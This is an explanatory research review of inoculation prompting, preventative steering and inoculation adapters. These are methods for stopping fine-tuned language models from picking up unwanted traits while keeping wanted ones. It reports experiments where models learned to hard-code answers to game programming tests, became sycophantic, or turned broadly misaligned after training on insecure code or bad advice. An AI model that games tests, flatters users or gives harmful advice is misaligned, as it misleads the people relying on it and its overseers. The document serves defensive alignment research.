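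Tan and colleagues put their inoculation prompts in the system message when they trained GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, and found no significant loss on knowledge benchmarks. Both results can be true, because a model could keep its general knowledge and still learn a new task less well. Nobody has compared system-message and user-message prompts on the same large model while measuring both general knowledge and task performance, so the user's message is the safer default for now.

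### Inoculating data that has nothing wrong with it

Developers often don't know which examples in a dataset are flawed, and many real datasets contain mostly good behaviour. If they add an inoculation prompt to every example, many examples will pair a request for bad behaviour with a good response. Wichers and colleagues tested this by applying their prompts to clean versions of all four datasets, in which the programs were correct, the divisor data contained no sycophancy, the reviews had no misleading pattern and the Reddit replies weren't toxic.

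None of the target-task scores fell significantly. The only loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The loss appeared when Qwen-2-7B was trained on the non-toxic Reddit replies, but not when it was trained on correct programs.

A mismatch between prompt and response is a plausible cause. If the prompt demands a rude reply and the training response is polite, the model is trained to ignore instructions. Contradictory examples could be especially harmful to Qwen-2-7B because it is a base model that has to learn instruction following from this same data.

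The programming prompts also contradicted their responses, since they asked for hard-coded answers but were paired with general solutions. There were far fewer of them, though. MBPP contains about a thousand exercises in total, compared with 24,000 examples in the main Reddit dataset. The number of contradictory examples might therefore explain why only one model got worse, but Wichers and colleagues didn't vary it, so this is a guess.

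Poorer instruction following could also weaken the protection. If training on mismatched examples teaches the model to disregard the prompt, the prompt will do less to explain later flawed examples. Wichers and colleagues suggest mixing in data that maintains general instruction following, though they didn't test this.

### Knowledge benchmarks after training on insecure code

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset of programs with hidden security flaws, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, and inoculated it with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested the models on MMLU and GPQA to look for damage to general knowledge.

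Accuracy fell somewhat below the starting model's, but inoculation doesn't appear to be the cause. The inoculated models scored about the same as, or slightly better than, both the models fine-tuned without inoculation and the models trained on secure code. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of code examples seems to have slightly reduced general knowledge, whether or not the code was secure.

They also checked that the models had learned what was in the data. When tested without the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code on 100 held-out requests similar to the training data. They did so less often on exercises from MBPP and from APPS, another collection of programming problems. Training also carried over with two other datasets. Models trained on examples of gaming simple tasks still did so, and models trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music still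 preferred the unpopular option far more often than before training.

Insecure code, though undesirable in itself, stands in for a narrow task in these experiments, and broad malice is the trait to keep out. The models still learned to write insecure code, so inoculation didn't block learning in general. Tan and colleagues suggest that this behaviour survived because their prompt asked for malice and didn't mention code, which fits with the praise prompts affecting only praise.

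This is still weak evidence about skills. GPT-4.1 could already write insecure code on request, so training changed its tendency to do so. Wichers and colleagues also note that the study doesn't measure whether inoculated models can learn new capabilities. A harder test would teach a model something new, as Chen and Arditi did when they tested preventative steering with new facts. An inoculated model could also fail to learn some of its training material without any change in its MMLU or GPQA score.

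Tan and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. The inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than the unprotected ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Wichers and colleagues used the same test on models trained on hacks and found that inoculation slightly reduced harmful compliance in Qwen-2-7B and Mixtral but increased it in Qwen2.5-7B base.

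### What "not significant" can show

Both groups base their claim of little performance loss partly on differences that aren't statistically significant. The true differences might be zero, or they might be real losses that the tests were too small to detect.

To see how small a loss a benchmark can detect, suppose two models answer the same n questions, and on a fraction q of them one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are about equally good, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly

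√(q / n).

With 228 questions and q = 10%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 4 points in each direction, so the test would usually miss a loss of 2 or 3 points. The standard error falls to 0.7 points with 2,000 questions, and to below 0.3 with the roughly 14,000 questions of the full MMLU.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports MMLU scores on 228 questions for four families of models fine-tuned on insecure code, without inoculation. None had a statistically detectable loss, but GPT-4o and Qwen3 each dropped about 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. If that interval is roughly symmetrical, it must also reach down to about −4.6, so the result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of more than 4 points.

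The main GPQA set has 448 questions. Models tend to change more of their answers when questions are near the limit of what they know. If 20% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.1 points, so even a careful GPQA comparison could miss a 3-point drop in accuracy. A comparison on the full MMLU can detect much smaller differences.

Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues trained three models for each condition and calculated 95% intervals for accuracy by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results with replacement and measuring how much the average varies. If they resampled the three run averages, as their description suggests, the interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. This is because one resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest run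 three times, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The range of three runs contains the true average only about three times in four, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

The inoculated models scored the same as the unprotected ones or slightly higher, so inoculation is unlikely to have caused a large loss of general knowledge. It may still have caused a loss of one or two points, or a small gain.

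The clean-data results of Wichers and colleagues also need careful interpretation. Their error bars usually show one standard error over five runs, so a difference between two averages must be nearly three times as large as either error bar to be clearly distinguishable from chance. To show that inoculation is harmless, researchers would need to state the largest loss a developer could accept and then produce a confidence interval that excludes it.

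### Larger models and wider benchmarks

Experiments from 2026 provide more numbers, though mostly for modified forms of inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced stratified inoculation prompting. Most training examples carry the inoculation prompt, but a set of clean examples, 5% of the dataset, carries ordinary or unrelated prompts. The developer repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training.

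Africa and Holmes applied this method to the programming and divisor tasks of Wichers and colleagues. Without protection, their three models hard-coded answers to new programming problems 87% to 99% of the time, so few of their programs could be correct. With stratified inoculation, hard-coding fell to 5% to 6%, and 60% to 67% of programs were correct. As in the smaller models, removing the trait seems to have restored most of the useful behaviour.

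After training with inoculation prompts, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.8% on greatest common divisor problems and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 99.2%. Inoculation therefore lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 for OLMo, the gaps between their scores and 100%. But models of this size could probably solve these problems before training, so the high scores aren't evidence that a model can learn the skill under inoculation.

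Africa and Holmes also replaced the English prompt with a new token, a "word" that they added to the model's vocabulary and trained to stand for the unwanted trait. In all five cases, accuracy was 0.5 to 4.9 points lower with the token than with an English prompt on the same examples, though most of these differences are too small to mean much. When the researchers kept the English prompt and changed only the set of clean examples, accuracy on the programming task rose by 3 to 5 points for one model and fell by similar amounts for the other two.

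Developers can also inoculate during midtraining, a stage between a model's original training and its fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and on most of them the scores varied little across interventions. The researchers conclude only that severe damage to capabilities is unlikely to explain their safety results. That limited conclusion is reasonable, because a difference of a few points on one benchmark could easily disappear in an average of eight.

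Dymkiewicz and colleagues give the most precise comparison. They trained six models with stratified inoculation and with ordinary fine-tuning, with three runs for each. They then tested the models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) and the 541 prompts of IFEval. The table shows how many points higher or lower the inoculated models scored.

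| Unwanted trait | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +2.4 | +2.7 | −8.4 |
| Capital letters | +13.4 | +11.0 | +3.2 |
| Poetic style | +20.3 | +7.5 | +3.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | +2.5 | +6.5 | −4.9 |
| Harmful financial advice | +16.8 | +10.9 | +7.2 |
| Dangerous medical advice | +1.8 | +1.1 | −5.4 |
| Average | +9.5 | +6.6 | −0.9 |

The large gains on MMLU-Pro probably don't mean that inoculated models know more. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find a chosen option, or if the model runs out of space before giving one. A model that has learned to answer everything in verse may well know the right option but fail to state it in a form the program recognizes. That would explain why the gain is largest for poetic style. Similarly, in the programming task, removing a bad habit allowed the model to use what it knew.

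The IFEval average is misleading in a different way, because it combines a clear gain for the model trained on financial advice with clear losses for three others, the largest being 8.4 points. These changes partly cancel, so the average over all six models shows little change in instruction following, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to +0.9 points. A developer training a single model could still see a substantial loss.

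These differences can't be attributed to the inoculation prompt alone, because the inoculated models also saw the clean examples five times as often. The IFEval losses also need a different explanation from the one suggested for the Reddit data. Here, the inoculation prompts asked for a trait that the responses did show, so the models weren't learning to ignore instructions.

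## When the wanted behaviour is suppressed along with the unwanted one

If a developer fine-tunes a model on replies that are both empathetic and flippant, and inoculates against the flippancy, the model may lose the empathy too.

Researchers have offered two explanations for why the wanted trait is suppressed too. The prompt may draw out some of the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, so the model learns less of it from training. Or the model may learn the wanted trait in full but show it only when the training prompt is present (conditionalization). A more narrowly worded prompt would help with the first problem, and more varied prompts during training would help with the second.

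### A linear model of inoculation

Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect of an inoculation prompt with a short equation. In simplified notation, it uses four numbers for each trait, all on one scale, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100:

- b is how strongly the starting model shows the trait under an ordinary prompt.
- e is how strongly the starting model shows it under the inoculation prompt.
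- d is how strongly the training data shows it.
- f is how strongly the trained model shows it under an ordinary prompt.

They assume that training continues until the model, given the inoculation prompt, matches the data. Under that prompt, training therefore changes the trait by d − e. Under an ordinary prompt the change is some multiple k of that:

f = b + k(d − e).

If k = 1, everything the model learns with the prompt carries over to ordinary use, and if k = 0, none of it does. Wichers and colleagues expect k to be between 0 and 1 in many settings.

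Suppose the data shows more of both traits than the starting model does, so that d > b. Full protection means that the unwanted trait ends no higher than it began, or f ≤ b. For any positive k, this requires

e ≥ d.

The prompt must draw out at least as much of the unwanted trait as the data contains, so that training has nothing to add. For the wanted trait, the developer would like f ≥ d, which requires

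e ≤ d − (d − b)/k.

When k = 1, this reduces to e ≤ b, so the prompt must not raise the wanted trait. When k is smaller, the prompt has to push the wanted trait below its usual level, so that the model learns enough extra during training to make up for what fails to carry over.

Ordinary fine-tuning would have brought the wanted trait up to d. Rearranging the equation gives the amount that inoculation costs:

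d − f = k(e − b) + (1 − k)(d − b).

The term k(e − b) is the loss from spillover, and it is zero if the prompt doesn't elicit the wanted trait. The term (1 − k)(d − b) is the loss from incomplete carry-over. It remains even if the prompt is unrelated to the wanted trait, so it corresponds to conditionalization.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the training replies are playful and empathetic, and the developer inoculates against playfulness. Asking the starting model for a playful reply also makes it somewhat more empathetic.

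| | Playfulness (unwanted) | Empathy (wanted) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary prompt (b) | 10 | 30 |
| Starting model, inoculation prompt (e) | 80 | 55 |
| Training data (d) | 80 | 80 |
| Trained model if k = 1 (f) | 10 | 55 |
| Trained model if k = 0.8 (f) | 10 | 50 |

Playfulness does not increase in either case. With k = 1, empathy rises by 25 points, compared with 50 under ordinary fine-tuning. With k = 0.8, the shortfall is 30 points, 20 from spillover and 10 from incomplete carry-over. To keep the full empathy gain at k = 0.8, the developer would need a prompt that lowered the starting model's empathy to 17.5 while still raising its playfulness to 80, and such a prompt may not exist.

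A developer can measure b and e without any training and can estimate d from a single ordinary fine-tuning run, so screening many prompts for spillover takes little compute. Measuring k takes at least one inoculated run.

Even perfect protection only returns a trait to its starting level, so a model that was sycophantic before training will still be sycophantic afterward. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a related problem on a version of the greatest-common-divisor task rebuilt so that models can't succeed through shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both corrected the user's false claim and supplied the right answer. If the training data contains only agreement with correct users, it doesn't teach the model to correct anyone.

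### How well the equation fits

Wichers and colleagues present the model as a rough approximation that won't predict every case accurately. They say its strongest assumption is that k is constant, and they note that k also depends on the scale chosen for the trait. The model also assumes complete convergence, but a short fine-tuning run may stop before the fine-tuned model matches its data.

The test of the equation used GPT-4.1 mini and 3,372 user instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. The model wrote target responses that displayed two traits at once. It was then fine-tuned on them with the addition of either "Write a response" or a version that named the unwanted trait, such as "Write a brief response".

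When playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one, the inoculated model kept almost as much playfulness as under ordinary fine-tuning and picked up almost none of the brevity. When empathy was wanted and playfulness unwanted, inoculation blocked both. Brief replies aren't especially playful, but playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the prompt for playfulness had already produced much of the empathy, which is the effect the spillover term represents.

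The estimate of k comes from ratings of eight traits, including optimism and skepticism, in each of four combinations of training data and prompt. Across the 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1, though slightly lower for the largest changes. On this evidence, nearly all the damage to wanted traits comes from spillover.

But the training and test prompts in this experiment differed by a single word. "Write a brief response" and "Write a response" are so similar that we should expect almost everything to carry over. A system prompt that describes the model as malicious is a much bigger change, and k might be much lower in that case.

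### Conditionalization

Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that wanted traits often fail to carry over to prompts without the inoculation sentence. All the learned traits, including the wanted ones, may become tied to a sentence because it accompanies every training example, even if it contains no request.

They tested this by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation, mainly with Qwen2.5 models. Besides the usual inoculation prompts, they trained models with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." An irrelevant prompt elicits neither trait, so e = b and the spillover term is zero. If a wanted trait still weakens, incomplete carry-over must be causing it. In other runs, they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the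 model had no single sentence to condition its behaviour on.

In one experiment, about 10,000 training examples paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one. When the pairs were French with capital letters and a poetic style with a skeptical one, using one fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait almost entirely. Rephrasing the prompt restored much of the wanted trait while the unwanted one stayed low. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed some traits partly or completely, and this effect grew with dataset size, which would make sense if the model needs many examples to learn to associate the prompt with the traits.

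The table gives Riché and Warncke's own ratings of the evidence. Two experiments appear twice because the researchers reran them and added citing sources as a wanted trait.

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait | Fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
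| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice with sources | Strong | No | No |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming simple tasks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hard-coded programs | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Reddit replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate |
| Reddit replies with sources | Moderate | No | No |

In most of the experiments, rephrasing also brought back some of the unwanted trait. It eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment with insecure code, and removed most of it with the data on gaming simple tasks. The exception was the experiment with French and poetic answers, where the unwanted trait did not return.

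In the experiments on citing sources, by contrast, inoculation increased the wanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke suggest that misaligned or toxic models cite less, so suppressing those traits increases citing. Under the linear model, another possible explanation is that the prompt makes the starting model cite less than usual, so training has to increase citing by more to match the data, and the extra increase remains when the prompt is removed.

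They also describe how inoculation can block learning altogether when the prompt asks for everything the data shows, such as "write insecure code" when the wanted behaviour is to write insecure code. With such a prompt, the starting model already matches the data, so e = d for both traits and f = b for both. An experimenter who measures only the unwanted trait would count this as a success.

Riché and Warncke attribute only part of inoculation's effect to conditionalization. They think that inoculation, when it works well, affects the unwanted trait much more than the wanted one, and that general conditionalization adds to this by an amount that varies between experiments. Their evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run, the models are small, and for emergent misalignment the "wanted" trait is a narrow harmful behaviour closely related to the unwanted one.

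Tan and colleagues found less sign of conditionalization in GPT-4.1. When they trained it on insecure code, irrelevant or neutral system prompts did not effectively reduce emergent misalignment, and only prompts that described the bad behaviour did. Training with a fixed sentence in the prompt is therefore not always enough to make a trait depend on that sentence, and larger models may carry more of what they learn over to ordinary prompts. The comparison concerns an unwanted trait, so it doesn't show how well a wanted one would have survived.

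### Restoring the training prompt

Conditionalization leaves the lost behaviour inside the model, so putting the training prompt back should recover it. An experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supports this. The training data was bad medical advice, which stands in for a narrow task, as insecure code does in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The training runs differed only in their system prompts. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answers to new medical questions resembled the training data.

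| System prompt during training | Narrow task, no prompt | Narrow task, prompt restored | Misaligned answers elsewhere, no prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | n/a | 37.4% | 69.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 0.048 | 0.787 | 3.6% | 75.4% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of that prompt | 0.292 | 0.762 | 16.7% | 75.6% |
| Unrelated facts | 0.473 | 0.772 | 14.3% | 75.8% |

The standard inoculation prompt gave the best protection, but without it the model scored 0.048, about the same as the starting model, and so appeared to have learned nothing. With the prompt restored, the model scored slightly higher than the unprotected fine-tune. None of this showed up in the MMLU scores, where all three models trained with a prompt were close to the starting model's 75.2% and well above the unprotected fine-tune.

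We can roughly estimate k from the row for unrelated facts. A statement about mosquitoes in Iceland shouldn't make the starting model give bad medical advice, so b and e should both be about 0.05. Training raised the score by 0.72 with the facts present and by 0.43 without them, so k is about 0.6. Wichers and colleagues found much higher values, near 1, when their prompts differed by one word.

The results with the evil prompt are harder to interpret because the prompt alone makes the starting model give misaligned answers 39.7% of the time on eight general questions. Some of the restored performance may therefore come from the prompt and not from training. Separating the two would require the starting model's score on the medical task under the same prompt. The paraphrases recovered about a third of the narrow learning, but misaligned answers rose from 3.6% to 16.7%.

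These numbers seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that an inoculated GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code without the inoculation prompt. The experiments used different models, data and training methods, and any of these could explain the different results. For instance, the Qwen runs trained a very small adapter and covered only one dataset.

### Spanish and capital letters

The experiment on Spanish answers in capitals is a good test of both explanations because the two traits seem unrelated. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it learned to write in capitals less reliably than it should have. When they inoculated it against capitals, it almost never used them and still answered in Spanish. They list the weaker learning of capitals as a limitation and say the reasons are unclear.

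Spillover is a poor explanation because "You always speak in Spanish" gives a model no reason to write in capitals, so e should be about equal to b. Incomplete carry-over could explain the loss, but only if k differs between traits or between prompts, since a single value can't explain why capitalisation weakened but Spanish persisted. Perhaps a language is easier to generalise than a typographical habit, or GPT-4.1 associates unusual formatting with unusual instructions.

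The damage didn't appear when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tracked the probability that this model assigned to ten fixed responses during training, using a neutral prompt. With Spanish inoculated, English responses in capitals soon became almost certain, while the probability of Spanish responses in ordinary type levelled off, so the model was learning to write in capitals generally.

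Riché and Warncke got a different result from similar data. Their fixed inoculation prompts weakened both traits, and rephrasing the prompts restored the wanted trait along with some of the unwanted one. Irrelevant prompts weakened neither trait and made both generalise better to ordinary conversation, which neither the linear model nor conditionalization would lead us to expect. So with the same pair of traits, the wanted one was weakened in GPT-4.1 and in one Qwen experiment, but not in another Qwen experiment. A developer can't assume that suppressing one trait will leave another intact just because the two look independent.

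### Leaving the prompt off some examples

If the loss comes from pairing every wanted example with the inoculation prompt, a developer can leave the prompt off some of them. Tan and colleagues did this with a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Without inoculation, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added an inoculation prompt for Spanish to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French, and inoculating only the French half made it answer in Spanish. The two behaviours were easy to separate here because no example showed both languages.

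*Research note on selective inoculation* covers a harder case with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using six datasets that each pair a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Every training response showed the wanted trait, which was either writing in capital letters or citing sources. Half of the responses also showed the unwanted trait, which was evil, hallucination or sycophancy. The experimenters put the inoculation prompt on every example in some runs and only on the half with the unwanted trait in others.

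For capitals, inoculating only the flawed half preserved more of the wanted trait while still suppressing the unwanted one. For source citing, it made a negligible difference. The note suggests that the model represents citing more separately from the unwanted traits, so even blanket inoculation doesn't disturb it. Under the linear model, the explanation would be elicitation, since a prompt about malice might make the starting model rant in capitals but is unlikely to make it add references. Counting capitals in the starting model's answers under that prompt would be a simple way to check.

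The experimenters also looked for conditionalization in the dataset that combined evil with capitals. They trained models with the irrelevant prompt "Bananas are classified as berries in botanical terms" and tested them under two ordinary system prompts. The banana prompt appeared to reduce evil when the test used Qwen's default system prompt, which the clean examples had also carried in training. The effect weakened under the other prompt. The real inoculation prompt reduced evil in both tests, but the model used fewer capitals under the unfamiliar system prompt. Leaving the inoculation prompt off may therefore tie the wanted trait partly to whatever prompt replaces it.

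These results come from one training run per condition, with 20 test questions for each trait. Hallucination also stayed high in all the source-citing datasets, possibly because the model that inserted the sources invented some of them.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues provide firmer evidence from five pairs of traits with three runs each. In testing their stratified method, they kept the examples and their frequencies fixed and changed only the prompts on the clean 5%. Replacing the inoculation prompt on those examples with one neutral prompt substantially strengthened the wanted trait in ordinary use. Using a mixture of prompts kept that improvement and further reduced how often unrelated prompts triggered the unwanted trait.

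They conclude that standard inoculation leaves it unclear when the model should show each trait. If all the French answers in the data follow the inoculation prompt, no example indicates that the model should speak French without it. Adding a few French answers without the prompt removes the ambiguity. This fits conditionalization well, but it doesn't rule out spillover, because clean examples under ordinary prompts teach the wanted trait directly in the conditions where users will see it. That would restore the trait whatever caused its loss.

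The variety of clean examples matters more than how often the model sees them. Repeating the same examples improved protection but didn't reliably strengthen the wanted trait, while adding distinct examples did. Accidentally putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples had little effect on either trait in ordinary use, but leaving it off flawed examples brought the unwanted trait back. It is therefore safer to use the prompt when it's unclear whether an example is flawed.

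### Does a skill learned in one style work in another?

Most developers care more about skills than about habits such as writing in capitals or in French. When an inoculated model learns a skill alongside an unwanted trait, it has to keep the skill without the trait.

One set of experiments, mostly on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, tested this without inoculation prompts. The researchers trained each model on two tasks at once, with answers in a different style for each, such as bold for one and plain text for the other. They then asked for each task in the other's style and measured how much accuracy fell. They chose tasks the models could barely do beforehand, so that training would teach a skill rather than bring out an existing one.

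On two simple tasks, the skill carried over almost completely between bold and plain text, and between hedged and confident answers. One task was recalling facts from 2024. In the other, a puzzle, the model looked up two symbols in a table, subtracted the resulting numbers and looked up the difference in another table. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from examples.

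Skills carried over less well when the style was part of how the model reached the answer. A model that learned facts while writing out step-by-step reasoning grew worse at answering directly as training went on, even though recalling a fact takes no reasoning. An unwanted trait could be tied to a skill in the same way. For example, a model that learns to solve problems ruthlessly may succeed partly because it is ruthless.

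The most worrying result came from chess puzzles, where accuracy dropped substantially when the model switched between styles unrelated to chess, such as bold and plain text. After about 5,000 training steps, accuracy in the untrained style began to fall while accuracy in the trained style was still rising. If inoculated models behave the same way, they would lose the most performance after long training on hard tasks, which is where developers have the most to gain from training.

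The evidence for that is thin. Chess differs from the other tasks in more than difficulty, including answer length. The models also often ignored the request to change style, and the researchers dropped results from the point where compliance fell below half, which left little data for some pairs. When a model ignored the request, it had tied its style to the task instead of the prompt. An inoculated model that did the same would keep cheating on programming problems after the developer removed the prompt.

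### Does the same reasoning apply to steering?

Preventative steering also trains the weights under one condition and uses them under another. Wichers and colleagues note that the "context" in their equation could be either a prompt or a change to a model's activations. If it is a change to activations, e is how strongly the starting model shows a trait with the vector added, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The model might lose a wanted trait because the vector also elicits it, or because the trained weights depend on the vector being present.

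The following is an untested inference. Tang and colleagues studied a different side effect, the effect of steering on refusals of harmful requests, and either cause could explain the lost capitals in Grant and colleagues' experiments.

A little algebra shows how dependence on the vector could arise. Suppose that training changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW. If we ignore the rescaling that real models apply to their activations, the effect on the layer's output during training is

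ΔW(h + αv) = ΔWh + αΔWv.

The term αΔWv is the same for every token. When the developer removes the vector for deployment, the term disappears, along with whatever the model learned through it. A larger steering coefficient makes the term larger for the same change in weights, so more of the learning can happen through it. We would therefore expect wanted behaviour to survive weak steering but not strong steering, as Grant and colleagues found for capitals.

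This kind of loss should affect habits more than knowledge. Steering applies a constant push, which could easily produce a habit that applies to every token, such as writing in capitals, but couldn't supply a thousand separate facts, because each question needs a different answer. Steering could still interfere with facts in other ways, for instance by changing how readily the model states them.

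Researchers could test this by adding the vector back to a steered model after training. If the capitals returned, and the starting model with the same vector didn't write in capitals, then the habit was in the weights and depended on the vector. As a control equivalent to the irrelevant prompt, researchers could add a random vector of equal length during training. If that also weakened the capitals, the meaning of the persona vector couldn't be the cause. The remedy for prompts might also work for vectors, in which case the developer would switch the vector off for examples known to be clean.

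## Direct comparisons with other defences, cleaned data and no protection

Instead of using steering or inoculation, a developer with flawed training data can penalise the model for drifting from its old behaviour, mix in good examples, correct or delete the bad ones, or train on the data unchanged. To judge whether a method greatly reduces capability or task performance, we need to know how models perform when trained on the same data with these alternatives. Two studies from 2026 compare several defences directly, though each also tests a new method of its own.

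### Nine pairs of traits

Riché and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used nine datasets whose responses each show a wanted and an unwanted trait together.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment (medical advice) |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment (financial advice) |
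| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Emergent misalignment (extreme sports) |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment (extreme sports) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B base | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

On each dataset they tested inoculation prompting, preventative steering at a coefficient of 5, and two other defences. Concept ablation fine-tuning finds directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted trait and deletes them from the residual stream throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without them. KL regularization adds a penalty to the loss when the model's token probabilities move away from the starting model's:

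L = L_task + λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

Here, λ sets the strength of the penalty. Riché and colleagues calculated the penalty on ordinary instructions unrelated to the task, usually 1,000 of them.

Their own method, the inoculation adapter, replaces the steering vector with a LoRA adapter. They train one adapter to show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the task. At deployment, they discard the first and keep the second. A "gated" version adds a small trained component that weakens the frozen adapter by a different amount at each token. In the "complementary-gated" version, the task adapter also becomes weaker at tokens where the frozen one is stronger.

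For example, to make the dataset that combines French with extreme sports, GPT-4.1 translated 5,000 reckless answers into French. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers with each defence. They built the inoculation adapter from a separate set of 5,000 general conversations, which another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. Each fine-tuned model then answered 48 general questions ten times. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it above 70 for harm and above 50 for coherence. An ideal model would answer in French and give no misaligned answers.

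The plain and gated adapters both left less misalignment than the best inoculation prompt while keeping a similar amount of French. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as the prompt.

### Keeping the wanted trait or suppressing the unwanted one

The table ranks the methods by their average scores over the nine datasets. Riché and colleagues scaled these scores against the starting model, the clean-data fine-tune and the unprotected fine-tune.

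| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | About as much as with no protection | Less than with steering |
| Preventative steering | Less than with inoculation prompting | More than with inoculation prompting |
| Plain inoculation adapter | Less than with steering | Strongly |
| Gated adapter | About as much as with steering | More than with steering |
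| Complementary-gated adapter | About as much as with inoculation prompting | About as much as with steering |

Concept ablation and KL regularization had worse combinations of the two scores, and KL regularization did worst overall. Among the older methods, steering gives more protection than inoculation prompting but loses more of the wanted trait. The adapters show the same trade-off, since versions that kept more of the wanted trait also allowed more of the unwanted one.

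On average, inoculation prompting reduced the wanted trait only slightly compared with no protection. This seems to conflict with Riché and Warncke's finding that a fixed prompt often weakens both traits. Weak prompts may be part of the reason. On the four datasets with emergent misalignment, the prompts often failed to make the starting model misbehave, and the last three datasets in the first table were chosen because no prompt could reliably draw out the unwanted trait. A prompt that has little effect on the starting model offers little protection and causes little spillover.

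The clearest case is the cipher dataset, which shifts the first letter of each French word forward 7 places in the alphabet, the second 8 places and so on, turning "oui" into "vcr". No instruction could make the starting model write this way, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training. Steering worked on two of these three difficult datasets but failed on sycophancy in the Gemma base model, where only the adapters had any effect.

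An adapter can also weaken the wanted trait even if it wasn't trained on the unwanted one. When the researchers attached a frozen adapter trained on an unrelated trait, the finished model showed less of both the wanted and unwanted traits. This looks like conditionalization on the adapter. An adapter with random weights of the same size had almost no effect, so an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough to cause the loss. Nobody has reported the equivalent test for steering vectors.

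### How far to trust the ranking

The differences between the best methods are uncertain. Riché and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling the nine datasets and say the intervals are too wide for firm conclusions about other data. For example, if a method's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.3 across the nine datasets, their average would have a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% interval of about ±0.2.

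The intervals for single datasets are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the 480 answers to the misalignment questions were independent, but the ten answers to each question tend to be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the true standard error would be nearly twice as large. The default settings also fix a single random seed, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

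The selection method favoured inoculation prompting and steering on the four datasets with emergent misalignment. On each, the researchers tried three inoculation prompts and three steering vectors derived from them, then reported the one with the best final score for each method. The score is the scaled wanted trait minus the scaled unwanted trait, so a model that keeps 0.7 of the first and 0.2 of the second scores 0.5. Picking the best of three noisy results makes a method look better than it is. With three equally good prompts and a standard error of 0.1, the best result would be about 0.08 too high on average. A developer who could do only one training run wouldn't get this benefit. The adapters didn't get it either, because the researchers used the first one they trained for each dataset.

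Other choices put the older methods at a disadvantage. A third of the datasets were designed to defeat inoculation prompting, which lowers its average. Steering used the same coefficient on every dataset, although the right strength differs a lot between models. KL regularization, by contrast, used the best of three settings for each dataset. On the three datasets where prompts don't work, the researchers found no suitable answers with the usual procedure for building a persona vector, so they had to relax its requirements. They were also testing their own method against the others, and included three versions of it. The results are good evidence that no method keeps all of the wanted trait and removes all of the unwanted one, but weaker evidence about which comes closest.

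The plain and gated adapters were at least as coherent as the clean-data fine-tune. The complementary-gated adapter was less coherent than the clean-data fine-tune on three datasets, but all three adapters were about as coherent as the unprotected fine-tune or more so. The researchers comment only on their adapters in this comparison. They tuned the training settings for each dataset partly to keep coherence high under every method, so a developer using untuned settings might see larger drops in coherence.

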